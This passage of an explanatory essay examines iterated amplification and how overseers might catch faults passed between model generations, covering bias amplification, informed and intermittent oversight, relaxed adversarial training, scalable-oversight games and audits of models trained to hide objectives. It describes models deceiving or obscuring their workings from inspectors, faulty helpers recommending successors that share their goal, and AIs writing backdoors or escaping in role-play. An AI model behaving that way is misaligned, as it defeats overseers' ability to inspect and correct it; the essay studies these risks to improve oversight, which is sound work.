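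The trait could also be present without showing in a model's answers. Without the standard instructions that the models had seen in training, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activations were still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. Adding that shift to the base model made it mention owls in about 19% of answers under the same conditions.

The trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for only the teacher's trait can miss the related one.

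In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that openly expressed seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy and superstitious optimism. When every generation restarted from the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed constant. In one set of 270 trials, only 12 showed growth, which they defined as a rise of at least 15 points out of 100. Slower growth, which might matter over many rounds, would not have counted. Growth was also fragile. In one test, a model's superstitious optimism increased after 24 initial examples, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth round. Growth usually made the writing worse, and one model eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

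However, traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when each model continued from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented this growth, and in the one exception it stopped after the second round. The setup that produced growth resembles the reward version of amplification with a single continuously trained network, if $H$ consistently prefers the latest model's answers. A real overseer would presumably object at some point, but might not object to a modest bias in estimates of tunnel costs.

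Biases that a model already has may behave differently from traits that researchers give it. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) trained models repeatedly on synthetic text and measured a gender gap in how well they identified people's occupations. The gap generally widened before the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell significantly. It stayed roughly constant when the models were trained on human-written text. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that repeated self-training amplifies a model's prior biases if the model learns approximately by Bayesian inference.

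A simple recurrence accounts for both patterns. Let $b_n$ be the bias in round $n$ and $b^*$ the bias that the network tends towards by itself. If each new model takes a share $\lambda$ of its bias from its teacher and the rest from its own tendency, then

$$b_{n+1} = \lambda b_n + (1-\lambda)\, b^*.$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, a 30% bias that came only from the first teacher falls to about 3% after ten rounds. But if the network itself tends towards a 30% bias, the bias reaches 27% after ten rounds even if the first teacher had none. Restarting from an earlier network would therefore gradually remove $A_1$'s errors about tunnels if they came from a few odd examples, but each restart would bring them back if the network tends to treat every railway like a surface railway.

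### How rare answers disappear

Repeated training can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that training models recursively on generated data can reduce the range of their output, an effect called model collapse. According to Vo and colleagues, other researchers replied the same year that mixing generated data with real data avoids this.

The basic mechanism is easy to calculate. Suppose one tunnel in 1,000 needs an expensive drainage system, and a model generates 1,000 descriptions of tunnels to train its successor. The chance that none of them includes such a system is

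$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

If a case is missing from the successor's training data, nothing in that data trains the successor to generate it. Keeping the original examples in the data prevents this. If each round adds a batch as large as the original set, the originals still make up a tenth of the data after nine rounds.

Amplification has some protection because the designers choose the questions, so questions about tunnels can't disappear just because a model stopped writing about tunnels. Rare answers to common questions can still disappear. A network that always gives its most probable answer ignores an overseer's random mistakes, but it will also say that no tunnel needs the drainage system unless the question contains enough information to identify the exceptions.

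Keeping all the old data isn't ideal here either, because old mistakes would then stay in training, whereas in the 2018 experiments they dropped out. Keeping every answer from round two, for example, would preserve the figure of 980 million for the metro. It would be safer to keep only facts that someone has checked and answers that $H$ gave without help.

### When a student does better than its teacher

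A student model does not always inherit its teacher's faults. In 2023, OpenAI researchers tested what they called weak-to-strong generalisation by training GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, the student performed much better than its teacher, and it came close to GPT-3.5 when an extra training term reinforced its own confident answers. On chess puzzles, training a series of increasingly strong models, each on the previous one's answers, worked better than training the strongest directly on the weakest one's answers.

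GPT-4 had learned a lot about these tasks before it was trained on the weak model's answers. A pretrained $A_2$ might similarly have learned that tunnels need pumps, and so might give a higher figure than $A_1$ did. But the OpenAI researchers also found that students began to copy their teachers' errors as training continued.

A theorem from 2024 by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur helps to explain when a student improves on its teacher. Suppose the student chooses the closest fit to the teacher's answers from a convex set of functions that contains the truth. (A set is convex if every weighted average of two of its members is also in it.) If $E$ is the mean squared error and $M$ the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's answers, then

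$$E_{\text{student}} \leq E_{\text{teacher}} - M.$$

The guaranteed improvement is therefore as large as $M$, the part of the teacher's answers that the student fails to reproduce. Random errors are hard to reproduce, so $M$ can be large. But a 30% discount on tunnel maintenance is a simple rule, and $M$ is zero for a network that learns it perfectly.

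## Checking each trained model before the next round uses it

Designers want to find a fault such as the tunnel discount before a new model starts answering subquestions. The proposals for doing this share the hope that a stronger system can check each model before the next round, no matter how many rounds came before. For $A_{n+1}$, that system is $\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)$. It should be more capable than $A_{n+1}$, which is a fast, imperfect imitation of it, and it also has more time.

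Hubinger agrees that such an inspector is always at least as strong as the systems that the model learned to imitate. But the model can become stronger than those systems if it finds a much more compact way to do what they do, and the method can compete with ordinary training only if the model finds one. Suppose $H$ needs ten calls to $A_n$ to compare two transit designs, and $A_{n+1}$ learns to compare them equally well in one call. $A_{n+1}$ can then make ten comparisons with the computation that the inspector uses for one.

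Hiding a fault may also be easier than finding it, so even a stronger inspector could miss it. Hubinger expects the relative difficulty to depend heavily on the inspector's interpretability tools, methods for working out what a network is doing internally.

Extra strength doesn't help against a fault that the inspector shares, such as the mistake about tunnels that $A_2$ learned from $A_1$.

### Informed oversight

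Christiano's informed oversight gives the overseer access to the model's reasoning. The aim is to find out everything the model knows about how good its proposed answer is. In one round, this could work as follows:

1. $A_{n+1}$, still in training, proposes a transit plan.
2. A second network, which shares weights with $A_{n+1}$, explains where the plan came from.
3. $H$ reads both and questions the helpers about them.
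4. $H$'s score goes back into training.

One of Christiano's examples is an AI that produces original art. An overseer who sees only the finished painting may not be able to tell whether the model copied it. A record of the pictures the model looked up would help, but it would miss any picture the model may have memorised in its weights. Another is an AI that defends a computer network, where a stream of bits can look harmless and still do great damage.

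Wei Dai asked why the overseer can't give a low score to anything it doesn't understand. Christiano replied that the resulting system wouldn't be competitive. By training on a lot of data, a model can learn that some actions work even when the reason is hard to discover. The overseer could study the same data, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it would learn everything the model learned. For instance, $A_{n+1}$ might have learned that stations near rivers tend to go over budget. $H$ loses this knowledge if it rejects every estimate that comes without a reason, but if it accepts such estimates, it can't tell one based on this pattern from a biased one.

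Informed oversight therefore requires interpretability tools to extract whatever the model knows that bears on the quality of an answer, and to put it in a form that $H$ can use. The tools must do this for enough answers to train on, but not for every answer. Christiano considers an overseer that uses ten times the model's resources acceptable if it judges fewer than one answer in ten.

If $H$ misses a fault in an answer, the answer gets a good score and training reinforces the fault. In the next round, $H$ relies on copies of this model to interpret its successor's explanations.

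### Intermittent oversight

With intermittent oversight, the designers let the model train undisturbed and inspect the result. Hubinger combines this with the imitation version of amplification, and in the notation used here it has four steps:

1. $A_{n+1}$ learns to imitate $\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)$.
2. Training stops before $A_{n+1}$ replaces $A_n$ as the helper, because this replacement changes the target that the next model will imitate.
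3. $\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)$ looks for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour in $A_{n+1}$, using interpretability tools and inputs chosen to provoke failures.
4. If the inspection finds nothing, $A_{n+1}$ becomes the new helper. Otherwise the designers fix the problem or try another approach.

The inspections have to be frequent, because a model that became deceptive halfway through a long stretch of training might start to obscure its own workings before anyone looked. The tools also have to work on a network that nobody trained to be easy to read. If training tends to produce opaque networks, the models may never pass the check, and the designers would have to either stop or lower the standard.

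Suppose that one new model in ten has a serious fault, and that a sound inspector misses a fifth of these. A faulty model then gets through in 2% of rounds, and the chance that this happens at least once in ten rounds is about 18%. Once it has happened, the 20% miss rate no longer applies, because the faulty model is now part of the inspector. Helpers with a wrong belief about tunnels will not flag the same belief in their successor. If the fault is a goal, they may have a reason to recommend a successor that shares it. Hubinger notes that a copy of the model can also stand in for $H$ part of the time, and copies of a faulty model would then inspect its successor without a person present.

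Saved models make it possible to repair a fault that is found late. In a discussion of Wei Dai's objections to this kind of oversight, another participant suggested using binary search to find the last model on which oversight still worked, then retraining from there. With 1,000 saved models, the search takes about ten inspections. It only works if someone eventually notices the fault, and if every model after the first one to fail inspection would also fail.

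### Relaxed adversarial training

Relaxed adversarial training makes the inspection part of training. While $A_{n+1}$ learns to imitate the amplified system, that system also examines it and estimates how likely it is to do something catastrophic. Training then reduces both the imitation error and this estimate. If $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability and $\lambda$ its weight, the model minimises

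$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\hat{p}.$$

A full inspection at every training step would take far too many resources, so the same participant proposed training a fast approximation of the inspector to supply $\hat{p}$ between full inspections.

Training this way discourages deception from the start, so the inspector might never have to uncover it in a finished model. Hubinger warns that the model may overfit to the inspector's judgement and pass without meeting the condition the inspector had in mind.

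For example, suppose training could produce either of two models that imitate equally well. One is sound but complicated, and the inspector puts its chance of catastrophe at 3%. The other has a fault that the inspector overlooks, and because it looks simpler, the inspector puts its chance at 1%. Intermittent oversight might let either through, but relaxed adversarial training would favour the faulty one because its estimate is lower. The inspector's tools therefore have to remain accurate while training searches for models that score well on them, which is harder than being accurate about a network that nobody has optimised against them. The next round's inspector would also consist of helpers that training had selected partly because this inspector overlooked their fault.

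Hubinger leaves open whether training on the inspector's judgement makes models more or less transparent overall. This training takes more of the overseer's time, but it should also make models more likely to pass the check. He also sees a risk in the reward version of amplification that a model which gains approval by fooling $H$ will obscure how it does so. But a model that learned to give $H$ useful information might help $H$ inspect more effectively.

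### Verifying myopia instead

Ruling out deception directly means ruling out every aim that might lead a model to deceive. Hubinger suggests verifying a simpler property that excludes deception, such as myopia. A myopic model doesn't take the consequences of its answers into account, so it has no reason to give a false answer for a later benefit.

The inspector can then concentrate on what the network compares its candidate answers with. This would require using interpretability tools to locate the comparison and show that no prediction of $H$'s later behaviour feeds into it. Without those tools, the inspector can still get some evidence by changing $H$'s rule for choosing a design and checking whether the cost estimate changes, but only for the questions tested. Designers could use myopia as the condition in either intermittent oversight or relaxed adversarial training.

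Myopia doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. $A_1$'s tunnel estimate may be myopic and still 30% too low. So even if every model passed, the next inspector could be badly informed.

Wei Dai raised the related difficulty that excluding one class of attacks on the overseer achieves little unless someone can list all the others. The other participant agreed and hoped to avoid needing a list by approving only models that the inspector can verify are transparent. If the inspector was unsure, it would send the model back for retraining. He thought this approach depended on a better understanding of what transparent optimisation looks like.

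### When training finds a flaw that the model never looked for

Inspecting a model for bad intentions will miss some failures, even with perfect tools. Wei Dai described a model whose reasoning has nothing to do with its overseer but happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. That reasoning earns a high reward, so training reinforces it. Training finds the flaw without the model planning to exploit it, so the model contains no plan for an inspector to find.

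This problem gets worse the harder training searches for highly rated plans. Suppose the overseer judges almost all transit plans correctly but wildly overrates one in 10,000. A model that imitates ordinary plans will produce an overrated one once in 10,000 attempts on average. If training instead picks the highest-rated of 1,000 plans, it selects an overrated one 9.5% of the time, and with 100,000 plans it almost always does. Wei Dai suspected that this problem had rarely appeared in past experiments only because they used limited computation.

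One of Christiano's replies was that designers can keep the trained model close to an imitation of the overseer, so that training can't lead it to strange answers. One such method, quantilisation, picks at random from the best-rated few per cent of an imitator's proposals. If it picks from the top 5%, all the overrated plans will be in that group, but they will make up only 0.2% of it. But the model will rarely give the very best plan, and Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide how much quality to give up.

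Christiano argued more broadly that the overseer's flaws need fixing anyway. Searching through many actions for the one with the highest rating is useful, and a competitive system must be able to do it after training as well as during it. Amplification also optimises, because it combines the choices of many people. He mostly hoped that security amplification would remove the flaws.

Wei Dai answered that a search by the overseer is likely to be safer than one by reinforcement learning. The overseer knows the situation and can decide how many candidates to test or which kinds to avoid, whereas designers have to set the limits on training in advance. He also worried that splitting tasks, which security amplification relies on, could introduce new flaws, much as programmers introduce bugs. This seems a strong reason to prefer imitation for producing answers, even if designers use a reward for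 transparency.

The other participant was less worried because he expected training to change a model slowly enough for an amplified earlier version to notice a developing problem. Wei Dai doubted this would always hold, since people sometimes see where a process is heading and jump straight to the end, and future training methods might do the same. The first rounds are also vulnerable because the helpers are too weak to be much use, so a person with good interpretability tools has to understand the model mostly alone.

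### How reliable is a chain of overseers?

The induction needs every inspection to succeed, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how likely this is when weaker models oversee stronger ones. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to catch or contain a Houdini. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, separately for each role. If the Guard's score is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

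$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

They then compared these scores with the models' general ability, as rated on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. In a chain, a trusted Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which becomes the next Guard, until the last Guard oversees the strongest model. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step.

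The table gives the estimates for a strongest model 400 points above the first Guard, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The Guard's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
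| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

A simplified case shows when a longer chain helps. Suppose scores in both roles rise point for point with general ability, and a Guard is $a$ points better than a Houdini of equal ability. If $n$ equal steps cover a total gap of $\Delta$ points, the formula reduces to

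$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - a)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

More steps make each contest easier, but they also add contests that the Guards have to win. For a gap of 800 points:

| Steps | No advantage ($a = 0$) | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

Christiano's induction relies on small steps, but these help only if finding faults is easier than hiding them when the checker and the model being checked are equally able. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when neither side has an advantage.

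Their games give mixed evidence about that balance. In three of the four, general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. In Backdoor Code it helped the Houdini more. The stronger models were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they did not hide them any better.

These percentages don't transfer directly to amplification. The Guards were single models facing stronger opponents, whereas an amplified inspector is a team that ought to be stronger than the model it examines. The researchers had also instructed the Houdini models to play that role. Finally, the calculation treats the steps as independent, which is too optimistic for amplification because a model that wrongly passes one inspection takes part in the next.

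### What audits find in models with known faults

A more direct test is to give a model a fault on purpose and see whether an investigator can find it. In a 2025 exercise, four teams examined a language model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it, and three of them found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that their success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. This is fairly good news for amplification, because the designers have all the transcripts. It is less reassuring about traits that pass through unrelated answers, since those traits wouldn't be visible in the transcripts.

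Human teams are expensive and can play each game only once. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built *AuditBench*, a benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring one country's interests. The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

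With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the network. It used an auxiliary model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Interpretability tools helped the investigator on some models and hurt its performance on others. Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence but the investigator couldn't form the right hypothesis from it, and sometimes a tool's noisy output distracted it from questions that would have worked.

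Nobody would tell real inspectors which of the ten guesses was correct, so their job would be harder in that respect than these figures suggest. But they would also have advantages, since they could compare the model with its predecessor and read its training data.

The success rate depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and then received stronger training against admitting the behaviour. Amplification also trains its models on demonstrations, namely the amplified system's answers, so the lower figure may be more relevant, although nobody would deliberately train $A_{n+1}$ to conceal anything.

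The most worrying result for amplification comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They then distilled the quirks into other models by training those on the first models' answers, adjusting the training so that each distilled model showed its quirk about as often as its teacher. Tools that read a network's internal activations still generally found the quirk far less often in the distilled models. This matters for iterated amplification because every network an inspector examines there is also a distilled model.

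These students had a different base model from their teachers, and all the models were small, at about a billion parameters. The traces might be easier to read in amplification, where teacher and student often share a starting point. But an inspector can't assume that a fault obvious in $A_n$'s activations will be equally obvious in $A_{n+1}$'s.

Planted faults are also an imperfect substitute for natural ones, and they can make auditing tools look better or worse than they are. Some training methods leave unrealistically clear traces. Others damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found such damage when they re-examined two published collections of test models for *How to train your model organism*. In one collection, the planted quirk was easier to detect from a simple reading of a model's activations when the model's general abilities were closer to the original's. So some poor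 audit scores may reflect badly made test models rather than weak tools.

A model may not reliably show a behaviour that was planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked 13 models from the *AuditBench* collection, and only seven showed their documented behaviour in more than half of the relevant cases and clearly more often than an ordinary model. The paper's method, which fine-tunes a limited set of parameters, worked on all seven. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence about faults that appear only occasionally.

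*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, argues that a model should have difficulty hiding deception from a sufficiently capable agent that can use many different interpretability tools. The investigator in *AuditBench* was a small model, so stronger investigators may well get more out of the same tools.

The evidence is less favourable for behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd cases of it. One model, for example, misread a short program because two variables were named "max" and "min", and renaming them almost eliminated the mistake. The researchers gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations had helped in earlier audits of planted faults, but none improved the predictions.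 Predictors from two other companies did no better with them. The tools usually revealed both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other.

The tools could still help find hidden faults, which is a different task from predicting the effect of a change. The study also shows that plain experiments can work well. Its automated investigator found the odd behaviours by sampling many answers, then changed the prompts to see what made a difference. Each investigation cost about one or two dollars. An overseer could test $A_1$'s tunnel estimates in the same way by replacing the tunnel with a line above ground. The maintenance estimate would hardly change, which would expose the fault to anyone who knows that tunnels need pumps and ventilation. An inspector consisting of $H$ and copies of $A_1$ would see the same two figures, but neither would look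 wrong unless $H$ happened to know about tunnels.
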